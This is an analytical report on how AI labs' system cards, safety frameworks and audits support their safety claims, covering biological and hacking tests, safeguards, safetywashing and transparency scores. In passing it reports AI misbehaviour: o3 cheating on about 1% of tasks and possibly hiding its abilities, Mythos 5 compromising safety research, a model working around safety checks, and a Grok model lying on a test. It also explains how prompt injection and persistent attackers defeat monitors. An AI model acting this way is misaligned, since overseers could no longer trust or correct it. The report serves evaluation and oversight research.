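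Labs do make real efforts at elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), both Anthropic and OpenAI tested versions of their models without safeguards, though neither reported training a model specially for the dangerous task. OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini also warned that its results were a lower bound, because better tools or prompts might draw out more capability. This warning matters because a lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but can't, without further argument, show that it is safe.

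### Deciding what score is worrying

Anthropic set a line for each of its main biological tests. Sonnet 4's results compare with those lines as follows.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4's result | Where that puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 1.70 times | Below both |
| Long virology task 1 | Under 0.50 rules the danger out; over 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | In between |
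| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.635 | In between |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the experts | Over the line |
| Bioweapons knowledge | At least as good as experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | Better on 17 | Below |
| Designing DNA that assembles and evades screening | One complete design | None | Below |
| Four sets of lab questions | Human level on all four | Close to human level | Below |

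Anthropic correctly wrote that Sonnet 4 remained below the upper threshold on the two long virology tasks. But the company's stated aim was to rule the danger out, which required a score below the lower threshold, and Sonnet 4 did not score below it on either task. Anthropic treated the test that used questions with images as saturated because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on it.

Some of the thresholds are strange. The control group in the planning trial averaged 25%, so reaching the threshold of five times that score would have required 125%. Ho and Berg pointed out that this is impossible if scores stop at 100%, and that the card does not give their range. Stein-Perlman called both this threshold and the one for bioweapons knowledge "absurd". Anthropic described a model beating experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons as well below the level of concern, though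 many readers would find that result worrying.

The planning trial was also small, with only a few people taking part over two days, so little can be concluded from its result of "1.70 times". Anthropic gave the control group's score as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. Suppose the 13 points are the uncertainty in the group's average. If the true average were 12%, Sonnet 4's users, who scored 42%, would have done 3.5 times as well, which is above the acceptable level. If it were 38%, they would have done only 1.1 times as well. If the 13 points are instead the spread between participants, the ratio is more certain than this.

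A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post defended high bars, arguing that the tests leave out much of what real work requires, such as remembering a long project and learning along the way, so a model can beat experts on the tests and still be of limited use. The laboratory trial later gave this some support. But the same commenter couldn't see why, on that view, Anthropic thought one of its two models might be dangerous and the other not.

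Anthropic didn't mechanically apply its thresholds in its own favor. Opus 4's users did 2.53 times as well as the control group, which was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic still judged the result too close to the threshold to clear the model. It cleared Sonnet 4 partly because Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman responds that being weaker than Opus 4 does not make a model harmless.

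### The unexplained step to "safe"

Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic reported results that often looked strong, then concluded that their models were not too dangerous, usually without explaining how the results supported that conclusion or what would have changed their minds.

OpenAI's o3 is his clearest case. OpenAI's *Deep research* card for an earlier product sets out the rule that applied: a model that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats needed security controls and strong safeguards before release. OpenAI said that o3 was "on the cusp" of this level but had not reached it. It gave results from four tests:

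- On long questions about the five stages of making a biological weapon, a version of o3 without safeguards scored above 20% at every stage. OpenAI said that the test was close to saturation.
- On 350 questions about problems in virology experiments, o3 beat the average human score of 40%. So did the much older GPT-4o.
- On questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing, o3 beat 63%, a score that put a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but not the 80% that experts reached by consensus.
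- On 108 open-ended questions about faulty lab procedures, every version of o3 fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54%, and all but one fell short of their median of 42%.

Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 did well on the first test and matched or beat the experts on the other three. The last result shows that he overstated o3's performance, but his larger point holds up. OpenAI gave no rule for combining the four results, so a reader can't tell whether slightly higher scores would have put o3 over the line. None of the four tests involved a novice, even though the line was about helping novices.

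Google DeepMind gave readers less evidence. It said Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" get people through the key stages of making a weapon. It mentioned open-ended testing but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison.

The evidence from the hacking tests was mixed. Given 12 attempts at each professional-level challenge, o3 solved 59% of them, and OpenAI's deep research product solved 70%. OpenAI concluded that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at the challenges, but didn't say what would be sufficient. It also tested o3 in two simulated computer networks, where the model could not complete an attack unless OpenAI gave it part of the solution. That test is much closer to the attacks people fear, and it supports the conclusion better than any score on the challenges could.

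Stein-Perlman admits he picked his examples of bad elicitation for effect. The labs he criticized were also among the more open ones, and critics have much less to quote from a lab that publishes nothing. In a footnote to the Alignment Forum version of his post, he says Meta tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking dangers without sharing the results, and Amazon published no results from its limited testing either.

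Ho and Berg reviewed much of the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. They thought the tests gave no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a bioweapon, but they couldn't rule it out, so they found Anthropic's caution over Opus 4 largely justified. If they are right, the evidence in 2025 could support the claim "we cannot rule this out." A lab that described its model as "below the thresholds of concern" needed an argument that nobody had published.

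### When the claim rests on safeguards

As the tests saturated, labs found it harder to say that their best models lacked dangerous abilities. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that the company wasn't certain Opus 4 posed a severe risk but had not ruled it out. By the end of August 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) rated the model's abilities in biology well above those of human experts, and cited safety training and extra instructions as safeguards.

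The claim had changed from "the model can't do this" to "our safeguards will stop people using it for this". In 2026 OpenAI made the same kind of claim about hacking. Its *Path to Astra* says that GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company had placed at its Critical level, and that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections, then judged that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The delay is some evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously. But the claim still depends on what counts as "sufficiently", as it did for o3, and is no easier to check.

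To support a claim of this kind, a lab needs evidence that a capability test does not provide. It has to show that its filters stop people who keep trying new approaches, that the filters run wherever customers can use the model, and that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and run it without filters.

OpenAI gave some evidence on the first point for o3. Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological information and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. When OpenAI simulated its monitor on these conversations, it missed four, a success rate of 98.7%. OpenAI acknowledged that this didn't simulate people who change their approach after the monitor blocks them. If each attempt had an independent 4-in-309 chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 73% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent,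 and a lab can ban an account well before the hundredth. Still, the monitor would be less effective against a patient attacker than the 98.7% rate suggests.

*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) gives a sharper example from Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had tested the model against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. In tests where the model operated a computer with extended reasoning on, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attack from 12.0% to 8.0%. When the attacker had 200 attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed was 42.9% without safeguards and 50.0% with them. Anthropic could truthfully have written that safeguards cut successful attacks by a third. Readers can tell that this would have been misleading because Anthropic published both pairs of figures.

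Samadi also cites a report in which Google DeepMind researchers found that many defenses that worked well against a fixed set of attacks failed when the attacker made small changes.

### Results before and after safeguards

A lab that relies on safeguards needs to publish test results from before and after adding them, as OpenAI did in the o3 card. Without safeguards, o3 could put together information on all five stages of making a biological weapon. The versions OpenAI considered for release refused every request for operational planning. Someone who read only the second result might think o3 is harmless.

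Bowen and colleagues work through the combinations of dangerous abilities and refusal. If a model has no dangerous abilities and also refuses dangerous requests, a lab can probably release it openly. If it lacks the abilities but doesn't refuse, it may be safe for now, but the lab needs better safeguards before it builds a more capable successor. A model that has the abilities but refuses reliably may be safe to offer over the internet if the lab keeps the weights secure. A model that has the abilities and complies is not ready for release in any form.

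*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) illustrates this with four models. The researchers first asked them weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests.

| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
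| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 looks just like GPT-4o if you consider only the first measure, and like Gemini 1.5 Pro if you consider only the second. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used the mild questions as a stand-in. They stress that this was a demonstration, not a formal safety evaluation.

Some labs report results without saying whether they tested the model with or without safeguards. Meta did this when it wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious people could do with Llama 3.1. The omission is a serious gap because Meta publishes Llama's weights, so anyone can remove the safeguards, and the result without them matters most.

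### Writing the conclusion

A lab's summary has to fit many results into a few words. Samadi describes how OpenAI rated GPT-4o's political persuasiveness "Medium" because the model's writing only marginally crossed OpenAI's threshold. Its articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professionals, although they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. Its voice was low risk, and its effect on people's opinions had almost disappeared a week after they talked with it. OpenAI reported all of this, but people will repeat "Medium", which in this case probably makes the model sound more dangerous than it was.

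More often, the summary compares a model with its predecessor. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for Astra that the model was "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", meaning that it responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to a set of difficult requests. That doesn't establish how safe either model is, or whether Astra did better on the test because of OpenAI's safety work or because it was a cleverer model.

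Ren and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations in the 2024 paper that applied the word "safetywashing" to benchmarks. For their main analysis, Ren and colleagues took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 general tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put each test on a common scale, then used a standard method, principal component analysis, to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on test *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that test, the model's general capability score is

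*c*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ

This number captured about 71% of the variation between models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A figure of 100% means the rankings match perfectly, 0% means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models do worse on safety.

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. The correlation with capability was 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 82.2% for a test of everyday ethics, compared with an average of 67.5% for the capability tests themselves. Tests of resistance to jailbreaks had correlations between −28% and −43%, and several tests of social bias were only weakly related to capability. More capable models were clearly worse on flattery, meaning they repeated the user's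 opinion back more (−66.8%).

Ren and colleagues found that nobody could reliably guess from a safety test's description whether its scores closely track capability. They asked the makers of new safety tests to publish how closely the scores track capability, and asked labs to claim progress on safety only if safety had improved by more than capability alone would explain.

If a model repeats fewer falsehoods, its users are better off whatever the cause. But a lab overstates the improvement if it credits safety research or suggests that the overall danger has fallen, because the same gain in capability may also make the model more useful to an attacker. The correlations between capability and safety scores come from 2024 models and could be different now. A low or negative correlation also doesn't make a test good. Ren and colleagues thought that WMDP, a set of questions on weapons knowledge,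 was not prone to safetywashing, since more capable models look more dangerous on it. A year later, Ho and Berg judged that WMDP often resembled a science quiz and that models had largely saturated it.

### Claims about what a model is inclined to do

Most of the tests so far measure what a model can do. In an alignment assessment, a lab tries to find out how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it deceives its users or works against its developers. In 2025 little depended on these assessments. Stein-Perlman wrote in the comments on his post that Anthropic itself did not base its safety case on them. They matter more once a lab can no longer say that its model is incapable of serious harm.

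Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control, concluded in 2026 that alignment assessments are less reliable than system cards present them. A year earlier, the o3 card had included METR's finding that o3 tried to cheat in about 1% of its task attempts. METR saw no sign in the model's output that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that the output would not necessarily show this. It added that tests on a finished model can give only limited assurance, and suggested testing models during development too.

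OpenAI included these warnings in its summary of METR's work, and it later acknowledged a similar limit in its own tests of Astra.

### Secrecy and a young science

Labs have reasons for leaving gaps in their arguments. Anthropic says in the Claude 4 card that some of its thresholds and results on weapons are too sensitive to publish, and that it shares the complete assessment with its outside testing partners. The US National Nuclear Security Administration evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks and gives the company only general findings and guidance.

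Ho and Berg accept that some of this secrecy is sensible, since a detailed grading scheme for bioweapons plans could help somebody write such a plan. But they doubt that this risk explains all of the secrecy. Knowing whether a trial's scores are capped at 100%, or how hard the lab tried to elicit the model's best performance, would not enable anyone to build a weapon.

The other defense is that nobody yet knows how to do this well. Anthropic wrote in the same card that it was unsure how help measured in a test translates into help in the real world, and that it had funded longer studies of practical laboratory skill. In 2026, Samadi notes, Anthropic admitted in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that it can't specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now promises to make a strong argument instead. According to *Section 2: RSP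 Evaluations*, an online guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model saturated many of the concrete tests, so Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low involved judgment calls.

Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy for a lab to explain how it interprets its results and what would change its mind. Anthropic's admission suggests that the second is harder than he thought, because a company that doesn't know which tests will settle the question can't say beforehand which score would decide it. It can still explain afterward which results it relied on and why it discounted the others. For Sonnet 4, that would have meant explaining why two virology scores in the middle zone did not count against the model.

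## What studies of the documents have found

Critics can find a few badly argued documents in any industry, and Stein-Perlman admitted choosing some of his examples for effect. Such examples don't show how common the faults are. Several groups have now measured that by scoring samples of individual claims, safety frameworks and whole companies. They worked mainly from what labs publish, so they could judge how well labs explain and support their claims, but usually not whether the claims are true.

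### How many claims outsiders can check

The largest count is in *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule's paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. It covers 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, Stanford University's program for testing language models. Mahule graded each claim on a three-point scale aligned with policy from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Of all the claims, 38.1% were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated, and the rest fell in between. Safety claims did worst, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

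Mahule gives an uncertainty range of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall figure. The range accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for the possibility that another reader would have graded them differently.

These figures don't directly apply to the leading labs. Hugging Face mostly hosts models that anyone can download, many of them from small teams, and Stanford, not the developers, runs HELM. Anthropic's 300-page cards give far more evidence than a typical Hugging Face card, but they also contain more claims that depend on private logs and unreleased versions of a model, so their share of well-supported safety claims could be higher or lower than 26.3%.

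Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, a smaller study from the same conference, focuses more closely on the leading labs. It tested whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, using only what the developer had released with each claim. About 13 (21%) passed. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 13% to 33%, and Chaudhury presents the work only as a proof of concept. The main faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and a lack of access to what a reader would need to check the result.

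*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a much broader survey, found the same faults. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to energy use. Companies usually published test results for their models' abilities and risks, but often explained too little for anyone else to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model that has already seen the questions may look safer than it is on a test of refusals, and more dangerous than it is on a test of weapons knowledge.

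### Bad news under a good headline

Judging whether a lab gave its worst result the prominence it deserved takes a close reading of the whole card, not just a count of its claims. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did such a reading of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

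Outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's own testing software, large amounts of computing power or settings that customers can't use. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about test answers that had leaked into the training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about those leaks.

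Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic's card disclosed three ways in which safety had got worse, but did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The British government's AI testing institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards were also less effective at blocking prompt injection, and the model handled self-harm risks less well.

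In its launch announcement, Anthropic told customers that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior "was low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Both this and the British finding can be true, because the announcement refers to an automated assessment of many kinds of behavior, while the British test looked at one kind, and seven times a very small rate may still be small. But customers who read only the announcement would not have learned that the model had become worse at anything. Simula found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, so it regards this as an industry-wide problem.

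How prominently a lab should present a bad result is a matter of judgment, and Simula's judgment is based on one team's reading of one card. Its other main complaint, which is easier to settle, is that Anthropic had added a safeguard that made the model perform worse on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. This appears to be the safeguard, described in the card, against using Fable to develop other leading language models. Two days after the launch, Anthropic changed the description, and the safeguard now switches the user to an Opus model, much as Fable's other safeguards do.

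### What the frameworks commit labs to

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, has done the most detailed scoring of safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each criterion, a researcher looked for the relevant passage and scored it from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary), giving less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". Two more researchers reviewed the scores for consistency, and the team averaged them, with more weight on the more important criteria.

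The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The possible gain was largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The median company scored 20% there, and a company with all the best practices would score 75%. In risk analysis, such a company would score only 39%.

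Low scores for risk analysis are to be expected in a young field, because nobody yet knows how to estimate the probability that a model will help someone start a pandemic. Immaturity is a weaker explanation for the lack of a risk officer or an internal audit, because companies have known for decades how to set these up, and some of the labs' own competitors already do parts of this.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure what a framework includes, so a company could earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. A careful company that writes little down would score badly. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

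A low percentage also depends on how demanding the criteria are. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's indicators, but a panel of outside experts does the grading. Five companies appear in both studies.

| Company | Score from Stelling and colleagues | Framework grade from the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
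| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two studies rank the frameworks in nearly the same order, but one study's results imply that Anthropic's framework lacks two-thirds of what it should contain, and the other's that it is fairly good. Some of the difference may arise because the institute's panel saw later versions. But Anthropic's later version had dropped the commitment to pause, which the panel counted against it.

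### Scores over time

The institute's index is useful for tracking changes because 35 of its 37 indicators also appeared in the previous edition. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic ranked highest with a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Anthropic got a C+ in late 2025 and again in July 2026. Between those two editions, Meta rose from D to D+, OpenAI fell from C+ to C, and xAI and DeepSeek fell from D to F.

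These overall grades depend on more than the documents. The two new indicators cover major safety incidents and military use. Another is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The reviewers also decided how much each indicator should count. The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a lab could get a better grade by convincingly overstating its safety.

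The findings on particular practices are more informative than the grades. In 2026 the institute found no human uplift trials for the flagship models it graded, including Anthropic's, though Anthropic had been the one company with such a trial in 2025. The reason may be innocent, since a lab that already treats its model as dangerous learns less from a trial meant to rule the danger out. But the public loses the most direct evidence of how much the model adds to the danger. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. One reviewer accused companies of "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences were marginal for the largest risks.

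The transparency index fell much more sharply, but some of the drop may reflect changes in how it was compiled. Its average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. For the 2025 index, the team changed the indicators and made several of them harder to meet, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the web page of the center that runs the index. The team also scored some companies for the first time, including xAI, which got 14.

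Some of the decline is real, because Wan and colleagues found that some companies had stopped publishing information they used to release. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Among companies that had taken part before, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Anthropic 5. Nobody can say how much of each loss came from the harder test.

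The rise in 2024 may be better evidence of what makes companies disclose more. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. So companies had been withholding a good deal that they were willing to publish when asked for it item by item. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for some companies, including Anthropic and xAI.

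The five best-known American developers in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The top three, led by IBM with a score of 95, sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers may ask for this information and reward companies that provide it, but three companies are too few to establish this.

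### Missing and late documents

These studies cover only published documents, but labs have sometimes launched a model without one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, promoting it as its most capable model. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the model card was still missing, despite Google's promises to the White House in 2023 and at a later international summit. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 that spring, saying the model was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. The White House pledge covered only significant new models, so OpenAI's reasoning may have been sound, but OpenAI itself decided which of its models qualified.

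In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The company said that it had tested the model internally. It published a card later that summer, after people had been using Grok 4 for weeks.

xAI was late again in 2026, though by less. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8, and the newsletter post *Model Drop* noted that it had no model card. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) carries the date July 14, and its first section after the introduction covers the model's scores on coding tests. July 14 is also the day on which xAI placed the model on the European market, according to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026). European law may have prompted the card, but the matching dates don't prove it.

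A lab can also apply an old report to what may be a new model. In February 2026 Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new tests after a material increase in performance. Gallagher, who wrote *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* for the Midas Project, a watchdog, asked Google whether it had published any new test results. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the earlier tests applied, and added that further testing had satisfied Google that the model could launch safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, and Google published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, but Google had not confirmed this.

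### Early versions or marketing

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky makes a serious case for thin frameworks. He compares them to a "minimum viable product", a first version that a company releases to find and fix problems. He helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, so he was partly defending his own work.

Karnofsky argues that the risks of AI are harder to quantify than those of older industries. Nuclear plant operators can put numbers on their risks because they concentrate on a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core. AI labs face a much wider and vaguer set of dangers, many from models that don't exist yet, and they have no accident statistics to work from. Researching these dangers properly could take decades. Karnofsky thinks it is unrealistic to halt AI for that long, and risky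 to continue without any safety rules until the research is finished. He would rather have companies publish rough commitments, try them out and keep revising them. He suggests that critics should worry less about rigor and look at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the open questions and eventually resolve them.

If he is right, the gaps should shrink as labs learn, and honest mistakes should sometimes make a lab look worse than it is. If the documents are mainly marketing, we should expect labs to improve what readers notice, such as length and the number of dangers covered, and to avoid promises that could delay a product, while their mistakes should usually make them look better than they are.

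The frameworks do well on Karnofsky's first test. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had published one, and a year later SaferAI scored 12. Labs also revise them often. Google DeepMind, for example, has expanded the dangers its framework covers to include manipulation, misaligned models and the use of models inside the company.

Labs still rarely give numbers for the thresholds that would trigger stronger safeguards. The Future of Life Institute says this weakness has persisted since earlier editions of its AI Safety Index. Over the same period, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous, and some now make their response depend on what competitors do.

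A lab might have good reasons to loosen a rule, such as learning that a threshold was in the wrong place. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies often don't explain such changes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab has learned something or is backing away from a commitment. They give one example that looks like backing away. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the limits for hacking. xAI released Grok 4 and then, in August 2025, published a final framework that no longer contained those limits.

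The direction of the mistakes is harder to interpret. Weak elicitation always makes a model look less capable, so even an honest but inexperienced lab would tend to understate the danger. Low scores on capability tests are therefore poor evidence of marketing. Disputes over what a lab's own rules require are better evidence, because inexperience gives a lab no particular reason to read those rules in its own favor.

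Labs have mostly prevailed in such disputes. Google reused its old tests for Deep Think. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" when explaining why GPT-5.3-Codex did not need extra safeguards. xAI's final framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Drew reported this as a violation of the policy in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*.

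Watchdogs collect cases like these because they look bad, and they have no reason to record cases where a lab applied its rules too strictly. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. Nobody has taken a random sample of labs' decisions and counted how many were too lenient and how many too strict, so the evidence that errors favor the labs is suggestive at best.

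Karnofsky wrote his defense about frameworks, and it works less well for the missing cards. A first version can be short and rough, but the lab has to publish one. If it has tested a model, it can describe those tests in a few pages on launch day, however immature the science is. Inexperience explains much of why the early frameworks were thin, but not why labs launched models without a report, and it is a poor explanation for four labs loosening the promise that could have cost them most. Commercial pressure explains both the missing reports and the loosened promise, even if the people writing the documents are sincere.

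Karnofsky himself later described that pressure. Under Anthropic's original policy, finding that a model had a dangerous ability could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors carried on. Gallagher quotes him as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he doesn't believe Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. If he is right about the pressure, dropping the pledge removed a protection but also made it easier for Anthropic to report honestly that a model is dangerous, because the company now has less to lose by doing so.

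## How an outside audit checks a safety claim

An auditor examines evidence that a lab did not publish, and can sometimes find out whether a safety claim is true as well as whether the published documents support it. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have since agreed to hire auditors by December 31. The pledges are voluntary, and "auditor or evaluator" covers several quite different jobs.

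### Testing a model, a rule or a sentence

Evaluators test the model itself. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risks, gives new models its own virology questions and laboratory-planning tasks, often before release. These tests produce a measurement that doesn't depend on the lab's staff, but they don't show whether the lab described its own tests accurately or followed its safety framework.

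An auditor may not need to examine the model to check whether a lab followed its own framework. In the dispute over Google's Deep Think update, for example, an auditor would have asked for the dates and results of the further tests that Google said it had done, and for the record of who approved the release based on them. Those records would have shown whether Google followed its rule on retesting. But this kind of audit doesn't check whether the rule itself is any good, so a lab that promises very little can pass easily.

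An auditor can also trace a single published claim back to the evidence. For example, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. To verify that, an auditor would need Anthropic's definition of a workaround, the logs, and the share of all outputs that the company monitors. The auditor could then recount a sample. Even if the figure were right, the model might still be dangerous in ways the figure doesn't cover.

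Readers can do a limited version of this without any access. Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, scores a claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, such as its scope, the evidence for it and the decision that follows from it. If *w* is a category's weight and *r* its rating, the total out of 100 is

Σ *w* × *r* / 4

Safeguards and remaining risk have the largest weight, 18, so a rating of 2 there earns 9 points. Samadi reports confidence in the evidence separately, because a lab can write a precise, well-organized claim about tests that outsiders can't see. Such a claim would get a high score but a low confidence label, which only someone with access to the tests could raise.

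### What "Frontier AI Auditing" proposes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed plan for giving outsiders that access. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check of a lab's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. The standards matter because a lab that makes few claims would otherwise leave an auditor little to verify. Both parts of the audit must rest on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Testing only the public product may be useful, but it isn't an audit in this sense.

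Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor who examines something narrower can assess it correctly and still misjudge the danger, which they call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might approve a lab's public chatbot while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. The lab might loosen a filter the week after the audit. A user might split a harmful task between two conversations that each look innocent. Or the public service might be well protected while the model's weights are easy to steal.

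To avoid these errors, auditors need information about the lab's models, computing hardware and decisions. The paper's list includes versions of the model without safeguards, training and test logs, incident reports, board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff. Auditors need the hardware information because any computing power that is unaccounted for may have been used for a model they don't know about. Records of decisions show who wrote a safety document and what pressure they were under.

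Few auditors will get all of this, so the paper sets out four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might be able to say | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Three weeks of testing turned up no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The lab's own statements, which the auditor mostly takes on trust | $300,000–600,000 |
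| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's workings, logs, unredacted safety arguments, interviews across the company | The lab's tests gave the same results when repeated, and it followed its release procedure | Anything outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years; all models, records and relevant staff | Computing records rule out a secret training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
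| 4, very high | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records | The lab has kept to an agreed limit, even if it tried to cheat | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The biggest change comes at level 3, where auditors start trying to rule out deception by the lab. At the lower levels, they look for mistakes and carelessness and assume that the lab is not actively deceiving them. Ruling out deception is much harder, and even financial auditors, who have far more experience, have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud.

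A higher level doesn't mean a safer lab. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a lab's safeguards are terrible.

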